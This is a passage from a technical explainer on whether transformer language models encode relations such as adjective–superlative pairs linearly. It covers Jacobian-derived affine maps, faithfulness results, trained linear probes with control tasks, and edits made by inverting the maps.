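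Direct measurements of superlative offsets in the output vectors of models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. For open models, they would take little compute, since they require only the table of output vectors and a list of adjectives. A model with a larger vocabulary should also keep more than nine superlatives, enough pairs for the shuffled comparison.

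## Approximating the transformer's computation by one linear map

A transformer uses output vectors only at the very end of a prediction. To complete "The superlative form of lucky is", it first builds a hidden state for "lucky" over several layers. It then carries information from there to the last position in the text, where it forms the hidden state that determines the next token. These steps are non-linear, but Hernandez and colleagues asked whether the whole computation still behaves like a single affine map, with the same matrix and added vector for every adjective.

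They computed this map from the model's derivatives rather than fitting it to word pairs, because a good fit would prove little in so many dimensions.

### From derivatives to a map

Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some intermediate layer. Let o be the final-layer hidden state at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the object. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, o is a function of s, written o = F(s).

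The Jacobian J of this function says how fast each coordinate of o changes when one changes each coordinate of s slightly. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, both vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so J has almost 17 million entries. Close to a given subject s₀, the function is approximately

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

This is an affine map, and every smooth function has a similar affine approximation near every point. The hypothesis is the much stronger claim that one such map also works for other subjects, whose hidden states may be far from s₀.

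To depend less on a single subject, Hernandez and colleagues average over eight of them:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven pairs as worked examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with a superlative than with another plausible word. Eight prompts were the most that would fit on one of the graphics cards used, and for most relations the results level off after about five.

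Eight pairs are very few for a regression, but each Jacobian contains far more information than a single pair because it describes how the prediction responds to a small change in any of 4,096 directions. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to eight pairs, and it did worse than the map based on Jacobians.

### Correcting the slope

The averaged map underestimates how much the prediction changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues checked this by moving in a straight line between two subjects' hidden states, adding up the true change in F along the way, and comparing it with the change that W predicts. The true change was 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals.

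They attribute this to layer normalisation, a step in which the transformer rescales vectors to a standard size, which removes differences in length. The shape of F may also contribute. If small changes to the hidden state for Miles Davis leave "trumpet" well ahead of every other instrument, F is nearly flat there, and a derivative taken at that point would miss the steep part, which lies somewhere between his hidden state and those of the guitarists.

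The remedy is to multiply W by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J, β is 2.25 for every relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why β changes the answers as well as the lengths. Part of the prediction, the average final state of the eight examples, is the same for every subject, and the rest depends on the subject. If β is too small, the shared part outweighs the rest and the map gives almost every subject the same object.

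Suppose the shared part gives "trumpet" a score of 2 and "guitar" a score of 1, and the part specific to Cat Stevens, a guitarist, adds −0.4 and +0.4. With β = 1, the scores are 1.6 and 1.4, and the map wrongly answers "trumpet". With β = 2.25, the specific part becomes −0.9 and +0.9, the scores are 1.1 and 1.9, and the answer is "guitar". (Rohweder and colleagues also scale the term Jᵢsᵢ inside b, which keeps the shared part fixed. Hernandez and colleagues leave b as it is, so in their version a larger β also adds a constant vector.)

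In GPT-J, the correction raises average faithfulness across all relations from 0.43 to 0.59. The exact value of β is not critical, since β = 5 still gives 0.52. With β = 0, only b remains, so every subject gets the same answer and faithfulness is 0.17, roughly what a constant guess achieves on these relations.

### Faithfulness across 47 relations

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top next token. The LRE's token comes from applying the LRE to the subject's hidden state s and passing the result through the model's own output layer. Any token in the vocabulary can come out on top, including "easy" itself. In this respect the test is stricter than the analogy questions, on which vector arithmetic almost never succeeded unless the rules excluded the start word.

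Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with about 11,000 pairs. Of the relations, 26 are factual, 8 concern common sense, 6 are linguistic, and 7 concern biases, such as the gender people associate with an occupation. They kept only the pairs the model completes correctly, which for GPT-J is about half, and repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples.

Faithfulness in GPT-J was above 60% for 48% of the relations. The table shows some of the results, along with each relation's number of distinct objects, which gives an idea of how well guessing would do.

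| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjective and comparative | 57 | 0.98 |
| Verb and past tense | 76 | 0.95 |
| Adjective and superlative | 79 | 0.93 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 0.88 |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 0.76 |
| Adjective and opposite | 95 | 0.69 |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 0.21 |
| Person and father | 968 | 0.07 |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 0.06 |

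The superlative is one of the relations that a linear map approximates best. Random guessing among the 79 superlatives would be right about 1% of the time. At the other extreme, GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of its answers at any layer. The model must retrieve these names in some way that one affine map doesn't capture.

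The relations that the linear map approximates worst mostly have names of people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets are too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because there are only 44 evolved forms of Pokémon, fewer than the superlatives, and faithfulness for them is 0.15.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. The relations that did well in GPT-J tended to do well in these models too, with rank correlations of 0.85 for GPT-2-XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B. The correlation between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B was weaker, at 0.58.

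Rewording the prompt had little effect on faithfulness. For superlatives, it was 0.93 with "The superlative form of {} is" and 0.92 with "What is the superlative form of {}? It is", where {} is the adjective. For capitals, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four wordings. However, Rohweder and colleagues cite later work with a trained probe in which the phrasing of a relation did matter. Both superlative prompts are also explicit grammar questions, and GPT-J may produce "luckiest" differently in the middle of a story.

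The subject's hidden state doesn't depend on the question. An LRE computed with the usual examples did about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject. So even before the text mentions superlatives, the hidden state for "lucky" contains the information the map uses.

### The offset as a baseline

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with simpler maps. The most relevant one for "easy" and "easiest" is a pure offset,

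o ≈ s + b, with b = mean of (oᵢ − sᵢ)

which they call Translation and which they modelled partly on word2vec arithmetic. They also tried the identity map, which passes s directly to the output layer, and an LRE computed from the subject's vector before the first layer. The full LRE came out ahead of all of these for every type of relation. The last comparison shows that the early layers matter, because they add information about the subject that its input vector doesn't make available to a linear map.

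The weaker result for the offset is evidence against one version of the idea that the superlative is an added vector, in which adding a fixed vector to a middle-layer state gives the final state. The parallel offsets in the superlative observation are a different case because they connect two vectors of the same kind, such as the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest". Here, s and o come from different layers, and the model may represent information differently in each.

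An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a middle layer has easy = (1, 0, 0) and lucky = (0, 1, 0), and that the output vectors are as follows:

| | Positive form | Superlative | Offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| easy | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| lucky | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The output offsets are exactly parallel, but the first two coordinates swap places between the middle layer and the output. Let each final state o equal the output vector of the right superlative. The difference o − s is then (−1, 1, 1) for "easy" and (1, −1, 1) for "lucky". These differences have a cosine of −1/3 and a mean of (0, 0, 1). Adding this mean to the middle-layer state for "easy" gives (1, 0, 1), so the offset baseline predicts "luckiest". It gets "lucky" wrong in the same way.

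An affine map handles the example by swapping the two coordinates and then adding (0, 0, 1). In a real transformer, W may likewise both change the word and convert a middle-layer state into a form the output layer can use. The poor result of the identity map suggests that this conversion is a large part of what W does. A fairer test of the offset would first convert s with a matrix taken from a prompt that only repeats the adjective, and then add a constant vector.

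### Why the map fails in later layers

The map also depends on which layer s comes from. Hernandez and colleagues chose a layer for each relation, using a second score that measures whether edits computed from the LRE change the model's answer. They chose layer 10 of GPT-J's 28 for superlatives and layer 3 for capitals. For athletes and their sports, faithfulness was good from layer 7 to layer 17 and then fell sharply.

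Their explanation is that a hidden state serves two purposes. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the state at "Messi" contains information about Lionel Messi, but it also has to predict the next token, "plays". They suggest that in later layers prediction becomes the main purpose and the model erases information that prediction doesn't require. To test this, they removed the words between subject and object, leaving prompts like "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi". The next token after "Messi" was then the sport itself, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

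This test is less decisive than it looks. Without the words in between, the subject's last token is also the prompt's last token, so s and o are hidden states at the same position. At the final layer they are the same vector, so the identity map is perfectly faithful regardless of how the model has used its knowledge of Messi.

Another, simpler explanation for the original drop is that attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, copies facts about Messi to later positions in the text. After that, changing the state at "Messi" hardly affects the prediction, so the Jacobian shrinks and the shared part of the LRE dominates. Faithfulness would then fall even if the state at "Messi" still contained the sport. Hernandez and colleagues mention this copying, but to explain why edits fail in deeper layers.

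Hernandez and colleagues also turned the LRE into a tool for inspecting models, called the attribute lens. It applies a relation's LRE to any hidden state and shows which object the output layer would then predict. For example, while GPT-J processes "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports shows basketball and the lens for universities shows Princeton, both correct for the former senator. They tested the lens on 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the fact. GPT-J's top answer was true in only 2% of cases. The lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. On prompts that state the falsehood and then instruct the model to repeat it exactly, GPT-J's top answer was true in 3% of cases and the lens's in 63%. GPT-J's own top three included the true answer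 in 41% of cases in the first set and 25% in the second.

### Word forms with the matrix alone

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested the parts of the LRE separately to see which one makes it work. They wrote prompts for the analogy relations in BATS and computed W and b for GPT-J and Llama-7b, a smaller relative of LLaMA-13B. They compared the full map, βWs + b, with the matrix alone, Ws, and the additive part alone, s + b. For the full map they used β = 7, which worked best on BATS. For the matrix alone, β makes no difference, because the normalisation before the output layer removes it.

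| Relations | Full map | Matrix alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 relations between word forms, GPT-J | 95% | 90% |
| Relations of meaning and world knowledge, GPT-J | 61% | 40% |
| Plurals in four languages, Llama-7b | 68% | 56% |
| Things and their colours in the same languages, Llama-7b | 70% | 19% |

Xia and Kalita tested superlatives, but they show results for individual relations only as bars in a chart, so the closest printed figure is the 90% average. A shorter version, *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models (Student Abstract)* (2025), reports that the matrix alone scores above 80% on most relations between word forms. Comparatives are missing because of a preprocessing problem. The GPT-J figures are somewhat inflated because each run counts the best result among layers 3 to 9.

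Offsets did badly on word forms and much better on meaning and world knowledge. For things and their colours, s + b alone scored 45% in Llama-7b, more than twice the matrix's score. The student abstract concludes that linear transformations approximate word formation well and that "concept vectors" don't. Static word vectors showed the opposite pattern, with parallel offsets for inflection and hardly any for world knowledge.

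The two results are compatible, partly for the reason in the example with swapped coordinates. Each adjective has its own superlative, so the map has to convert the adjective's identity accurately from its middle-layer form to its output form, which s + b cannot do. There are few colours, so a fixed vector that makes all of them more likely can get many answers right with only a little information from s.

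The matrix can also add a constant without any b. Let s̄ be the average hidden state of the adjectives. Then

Ws = Ws̄ + W(s − s̄)

and the first term is the same vector for every adjective. In the example, suppose all adjectives share a third coordinate in the middle layer, so that easy = (1, 0, 1) and lucky = (0, 1, 1). A matrix that swaps the first two coordinates and keeps the third gives (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which are the output vectors of "easiest" and "luckiest". No b is necessary, and the superlative is still an exact offset of (0, 0, 1) from the positive form.

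So the success of the matrix alone doesn't show whether the model adds a constant superlative vector. Subtracting s̄ from the hidden states before multiplying would help test this. If the matrix then stopped producing superlatives, the shared term Ws̄ would have been supplying them.

Xia and Kalita also compared b with the average offset, o − s, and found that the two point in similar directions. In a two-dimensional projection for animals and their young, b accounted for most of the movement towards the objects, while W arranged the points in a pattern similar to that of the objects. A large movement shared by all subjects can still leave the order of the candidates mostly unchanged, which may be why dropping b reduces performance so little for word forms.

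### What a matching first token shows

Faithfulness compares only the first token of the object, so it can't distinguish between superlatives that share one. Hernandez and colleagues found that their 79 superlatives have 77 different first tokens in GPT-J's tokenizer and 78 in LLaMA's, so a match nearly always identifies the right adjective.

The map can get full credit without identifying a superlative. If a tokenizer splits "luckiest" into "luck" and "iest", the map gets full credit for "luck", which is also the start of "luckier". The map doesn't describe the later step in which the model adds the ending. If the tokenizer splits "cleverest" into "clever" and "est", a map that just copies the adjective also gets full credit. Only single-token superlatives test whether the map produces the superlative form.

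LLaMA often splits superlatives into several tokens. It has the same vocabulary as LLaMA-2, for which Park and colleagues were left with only nine superlative pairs. The first tokens are nearly all different, but they could be even if the superlatives were split, because "luck" and "clever" also differ. GPT-J's larger vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens should contain more whole superlatives, but it probably also splits a word as rare as "luckiest".

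Xia and Kalita counted whole words and stems for three other relations in GPT-J, using the matrix alone at a fixed layer.

| Relation | Correct whole form | Stem | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurals (child, children) | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Nouns in "-tion" (install, installation) | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Nouns in "-ness" (happy, happiness) | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The plurals are convincing and include irregular ones like "children" and "women", which a simple rule about endings would not produce. For "-ness", the matrix mostly produces the beginning of the word, so agreement with the model on the first token shows little about how the adjective becomes a noun. Superlatives could resemble either case, depending on how many are single tokens. The 0.93 from Hernandez and colleagues would be easier to interpret with a separate figure for single-token superlatives.

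Prefixes show the opposite problem. The words in the "un-" relation have only seven different first tokens, and those in the "over-" relation only four, so always answering "un" or "over" would usually be right. b can supply that constant answer, and Xia and Kalita find that prefix relations, unlike other word-form relations, gain a lot from b.

This suggests a less linguistic reading of the result, in which the matrix supplies what differs between the objects and b supplies what they share, as far as either appears in the first token. The shared part of "unable" and "unhappy" comes first, so it is scored. In "luckiest" and "cleverest", the shared ending often falls outside the scored token. When it does, dropping b would not lower the score even if b contained the whole superlative ending.

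Default answers can inflate the score in another way. When Rohweder and colleagues tested a newer model on which university each of 91 people attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. A map can match most of the 91 answers without any information about the person.

### Newer models

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the Jacobian method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025 that is much newer than GPT-J and the first LLaMA models, and got similar results for facts. Faithfulness was 87.5% for countries and capitals and 7.5% for people and their fathers, compared with 88% and 7% in GPT-J. They chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so these figures may be slightly too high. Their study covers 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. It leaves out superlatives and other word relations because its main method relies on what a subject "is known for", which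 makes no sense for "lucky".

Other recent work fits the map instead of taking derivatives. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, train W and b directly and count how often the resulting map gives the correct object token. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, use ridge regression, which penalises large entries in W, on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fit the map on three quarters of the pairs and test it on the rest. They measure how much closer in direction the map brings the subject's vector to the object's.

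This test is less strict than faithfulness. Lu and colleagues report linearity values of 0.92 for stars and their constellations and 0.62 for companies and their CEOs, whereas faithfulness in GPT-J was 0.41 and 0.06. A map that ignored the subject and always returned the average object could also improve the cosine if the objects' vectors are similar. The two measures still rank relations similarly, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.90 across 28 relations in the four models. The contrast between linear and non-linear relations therefore persisted when the models and method changed.

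The newest evidence on word forms comes from models that do not generate text. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* tests an extended version of BATS on GloVe's static word vectors and on RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two transformers that turn text into vectors. It reports near-perfect linear encodings for inflection and derivation, and much larger errors for meaning and world knowledge. The two transformers are generally more linear than GloVe. The superlative results for text generators described here come from GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and the first LLaMA models, all from 2023 or earlier.

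## Linear probes trained on hidden states

The LRE is computed from the model's derivatives at a few examples, so it misses whatever those derivatives don't capture. A trained probe, however, can find a flat boundary that separates hidden states with different answers, even if the model doesn't use that boundary.

This freedom also lets a probe memorize which words are superlatives. If a probe correctly classifies the hidden state of "easiest" as a superlative, the model may represent all superlatives in a similar way. But if the hidden states only identify the word, the probe can still learn a list in which "easiest" is a superlative and "table" is not. It would then do well on every new sentence that contains a listed word, although the grammatical knowledge would be in the probe rather than the model.

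### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary word labels. Hewitt and Liang trained the probe on the real labels and, as a control task, on a random label for each word. In their main example, the real task is to name a word's part of speech, using 45 tags. In the control task, "easiest" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. Since no rule connects the words with their labels, the probe has to learn them one by one. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

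A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising random labels. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a lot.

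*Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on a real task and a control task, can mislead. It tests a probe that works by adding a prompt to the model. This probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks wrongly assume the hidden states contain nothing that helps with random labels. A probe can learn these labels only if the hidden states identify the word, so the control score also depends on the model.

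*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, which makes memorising the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, so memorising takes extra bits.

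Control tasks remain a standard baseline, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. But the control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will help a model when copied into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising positions. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

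*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports linear probes that identify the grammatical form of English words, including superlatives, with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. Their selectivity is 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages, so they do much more than memorise. Comparatives and superlatives are among the forms with the most errors. The probes detect whether a word is a superlative, but they don't test whether "luckiest" can be predicted from "lucky".

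### A probe for the model's own answers

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, built a probe that comes closer to relational linearity. It has to reproduce the model's answer to a question about a text, given only the hidden state of the text alone, without the question. For example, the text might be "Yesterday, we watched a movie" and the question might be about its tense, with "past", "present" and "future" as the candidate answers.

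Their definition is a special case of a more general one by Marconato and colleagues. A model satisfies it for a question q if there are a weight vector w and a number b for each candidate answer such that, for every text s,

p(y | s, q) = exp(w_y·h(s) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_z·h(s) + b_z)

where h(s) is the hidden state at the last token of the text and the sum runs over all candidates z. The left side is the model's probability for answer y after it has seen both text and question, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to one. The right side is a linear layer followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A weaker version of the definition only requires both sides to have the same top answer.

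With two candidates, such as "true" and "false", the probe only has to reproduce the log-odds between them, which takes one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. This requires much less than mapping each of 79 adjectives to its superlative.

The method would also be hard to apply to superlatives, because the probe has separate weights for each answer. If "lucky" is left out of the training data, the probe has no examples from which to learn when "luckiest" is right. If other sentences with "lucky" are included, the probe can memorize the pair. A probe trained to predict the object's output vector, like those in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem because it doesn't need separate weights for each object.

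### Training and trivial cases

Valer and colleagues train the probe to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives the answers probabilities p and the probe gives them probabilities r, the divergence is

D(p ‖ r) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / r(y)]

The divergence is zero if the probe and the model give exactly the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. (The formula in the study has the fraction upside down, which would make the values negative, but the reported values are positive.) Suppose the model gives "past" a probability of 0.9 and "present" 0.1. A probe that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.23. Both probes have "past" as their top answer, so only the divergence shows that the first is closer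 to the model.

The training data are the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label the texts. The probe can also succeed when the model is wrong, because it only has to reproduce the model's answer.

As a baseline, Valer and colleagues trained the same probe after shuffling the hidden states, so that each one was paired with the answer to a different text. On new texts, this probe should do no better than guessing. If the original probe beats it, the hidden states contain some linear information about the answers, but the probe may still have learned the task itself, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern. For example, a classifier that only counts words could tell Dutch from Thai and would easily beat the shuffled baseline. A closer equivalent of a control task would give each verb form a random tense and keep that tense in every sentence.

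A model that gives the same answer to every text satisfies the definition trivially, since the weights can be zero. To detect this, Valer and colleagues compute a collapse score,

c = 1 − H(average answer) + average H(answer)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is scaled to run from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to 1, when all answers are equally likely. If a model always answers "true" with certainty, both entropies are 0 and c is 1. If it always gives 50% to each answer, both are 1 and c is 1 again. If it answers "true" with certainty for half the texts and "false" for the rest, the average answer has an entropy of 1, each single answer has an entropy of 0, and c is 0.

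The collapse score c also gives a stricter baseline than shuffling. A probe that uses no information about the text does best by always predicting the model's average distribution over the k candidates, which gives a mean divergence of (1 − c) ln k.

### Four questions, two models

The study covers the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The four questions are which of 20 languages a sentence is in, which of three tenses it uses, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. Each question has its own set of 8,090 to 10,000 sentences, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

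Testing on separate sentences is as essential for probes as for affine maps, because a linear probe on Llama's 4,096 coordinates could fit almost any random labelling of the roughly 7,300 training sentences for truthfulness.

The table gives the results for a middle layer of each model. Agreement is the F1 score between the probe's top answers and the model's. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The last column is calculated from the collapse scores using the formula above.

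| Model and question | Collapse score | Agreement with model | Divergence, trained probe | Divergence, shuffled | Divergence, constant answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, language | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 2.04 | 1.62 |
| Llama, tense | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Llama, fact or opinion | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
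| Gemma, language | 0.22 | 0.62 | 2.19 | 6.16 | 2.34 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Gemma, fact or opinion | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

For Llama, the definition nearly holds on all four questions, including the one about facts and opinions, where Llama was slightly less accurate than always giving the most common label. The probe could still recover most of Llama's answers to that question, even though they were often wrong.

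The results for Gemma are weaker than the agreement scores suggest. On truthfulness, the probe has the same top answer as Gemma about nine times out of ten, yet its divergence is only a little below that of a constant answer. Gemma usually gives one answer a very high probability, so the divergence is large when the probe confidently picks another. If one sentence in ten has a divergence of 4 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.4. Gemma's answers on truthfulness therefore satisfy the weaker definition fairly well but the strict one poorly. On language, the probe is far better than the shuffled baseline but hardly better than a constant answer.

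Gemma gives almost the same answer to every sentence when asked about facts and opinions, so a constant answer would achieve a divergence of 0.06. A divergence of 0.26 is therefore poor on this question, even though it is much lower than the 2.19 for language.

### Why the LRE did worse

Valer and colleagues also tested the LRE of Hernandez and colleagues. It came close to the trained probe only on truthfulness, where it did slightly better than the probe in Gemma, with an agreement of 0.92 and a divergence of 0.10. On tense in Gemma, its agreement was 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the probe. Valer and colleagues conclude that the LRE's approximation misses linear properties that their probe detects.

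This is plausible because derivatives taken at clear examples of "past" and "future" can miss a steep change between them, whereas the probe is trained on examples from both sides.

The comparison isn't fair enough to establish this, though. The two methods used different prompts, which changed the models' answers. With the LRE's prompt, Llama strongly favoured "False" on the question about facts and opinions, and Gemma favoured "Arabic" and "Swahili" on language. The two methods were therefore approximating different answers, as Valer and colleagues acknowledge. The LRE also had five examples, while the probe had thousands. And for four of the eight combinations of model and question, the best scaling factor β was 5, the largest value tested, so a larger one might have done better. A fairer test would run both methods on the same prompt.

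The probe has a clearer advantage in speed. Estimating the LRE took about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer, whereas training and testing the probe on all layers took about 40 minutes.

### Layers, phrasing and the order of the prompt

In Llama, the probe recovers answers about language and tense well from the early layers onwards, while its recovery of answers about truthfulness and about fact versus opinion improves up to the middle layers. Gemma shows a similar pattern except on facts and opinions. The divergence often rises again in the last layers. The early success on language and tense is consistent with the probe using surface cues, such as the word "will".

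Rephrasing had little effect on Llama. When Valer and colleagues asked about truthfulness with the answers "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No", agreement was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for "True" and "False". Asking about a sentence's language in Italian instead of English lowered agreement from 0.98 to 0.90. Gemma was more sensitive. Its agreement on language fell from 0.62 to 0.51 when the question was in Italian or Spanish, and for truthfulness the wording mattered mainly in the early layers. Because each phrasing had its own probe, similar scores show that every version is about equally easy to recover, but not that one set of weights would work for all of them.

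Valer and colleagues name two main limitations. Their sentences all have well-defined answers, whereas the definition covers every possible text. Their prompts also began with the question as an instruction, followed by the sentence and a cue such as "Truthfulness:", although the definition puts the text before the question. They warn that their results might not carry over to the definition's order.

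The order of the text and the question matters because a hidden state depends only on what precedes it. If the text comes first, its hidden states are the same with or without the question, so the probe reads a vector that the model also has when it answers. If the question comes first, the model can process the text differently. The probe then uses hidden states from one run to predict answers from another.

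### Which relation, and which parent

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) trains linear probes to identify the relation, whereas the usual approach is to fix the relation and predict the object. A model fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "wife of Bollywood actor, Jackie Shroff and mother of Tiger Shroff", and the probe reads the model's internal state just before the second name.

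With five candidate relations and five training examples of each, the best probe was right 91.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. It used the separate contributions of the model's attention heads, the units that copy information between positions. A probe on the combined attention output scored 86.8%. A probe limited to what the heads copied from the first entity's last token scored 64.6%, so much of the evidence came from other words in the sentence. With 16 candidate relations, the average F1 score across four models was between 67% and 72%. In Llama-3.1-8B, F1 ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for the constellation a star belongs to. Precision was lower for relations with many possible objects, and for relations whose subjects and objects were also connected in other ways.

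A probe could reach such scores by spotting typical words, like "bridge" for the relation "crosses". Popovič and Färber checked this and found that only 5% to 8% of errors fitted such a shortcut. However, a shortcut that works produces no errors, so this figure does not show how many correct answers depend on one. Nearly half of the evidence in favour of the probes' answers came from words typical of the predicted relation. The experiment also has no cases without a relation. It shows only that the model represents which relation the sentence expresses, and does not test whether a linear map leads from subject to object.

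Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They averaged Jacobians, as in the LRE, to build a separate map for each level in each of five domains, such as places and people. They then ran the map backwards from the hidden state for "Japan" to get a vector typical of things in Japan. They assigned each new place to the country whose vector had the largest dot product with the place's hidden state.

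They tested the maps on new material. For places, they computed the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama-3.1-8B, the derivative method's accuracy was 0.68 for places, 0.89 for people and 0.93 for organisations. A linear support vector machine, another kind of trained probe, scored 0.55, 0.63 and 0.72, even though its training included some of the test data. Valer and colleagues found the opposite, that a trained probe beat the derivative method.

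The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Valer's probe had thousands of examples for a few fixed answers. In Sakata's test, most answers were absent from the training data, and a classifier has no weights for such answers. The Jacobian map can build a vector for a new country from the model's representation of it. Superlatives resemble Sakata's test, since each adjective has a new answer.

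Sakata and colleagues also found that performance peaked when they limited the inverse map to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. When they applied one domain's map to another domain, accuracy often stayed fairly high. But using the same vectors to edit hidden states became much less effective, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never changed the model's answer as intended. A linear method can therefore read information from a hidden state along directions that have little influence on the model's predictions.

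## Interventions on hidden states

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Suppose a state has two coordinates that are always equal in ordinary text, (1, 1) for "lucky" and (−1, −1) for "easy", and the later layers use only the first. A probe could correctly identify the word from either coordinate, so we have to change the coordinates separately to find out which one the later layers use. Changing the state for "lucky" to (1, −1) leaves the answer as "luckiest", while changing it to (−1, 1) makes the answer "easiest".

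Some experiments keep the relation and change the subject, so that a prompt about "lucky" produces "easiest". Others keep the subject and change the relation, so that a model about to repeat "China" produces "Beijing". The idea that a model forms the superlative by adding a vector is about changing the relation, so even successful edits of the subject can't show whether it is true.

### Running the LRE backwards

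Hernandez and colleagues inverted their LREs to see whether GPT-J uses the directions in them. Take the prompt "The superlative form of lucky is", and let s be the hidden state for "lucky" and o the final state from which the model predicts "luckiest". The same prompt with "easy" gives s′ and o′. If the LRE holds for both words, then o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b. Subtracting removes b:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

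The change that turns s into s′ is therefore (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o). Hernandez and colleagues found that larger changes worked better, so they dropped the factor 1/β:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

GPT-J's β of 2.25 makes the edit 2.25 times as long as the LRE alone gives. The edit adds Δs to the state for "lucky" after one layer, and the model continues from there. The edit succeeds if the first token of "easiest" becomes the top prediction, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

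The exact inverse of W works badly for computing edits. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a hundredth of its size, and the desired change in o is (2, 0.1), where the 0.1 is an error in the approximation. The inverse gives Δs = (1, 10), so a small error has become most of the edit. Ignoring the direction that W shrinks gives (1, 0). Hernandez and colleagues do this with a low-rank inverse, which keeps only the directions that W stretches most. In GPT-J, causality rose as they kept more directions, up to about 256 of the 4,096, and then fell. Faithfulness stayed level, because weak directions contribute little when one multiplies by W, even though they contribute a lot when one multiplies by its inverse.

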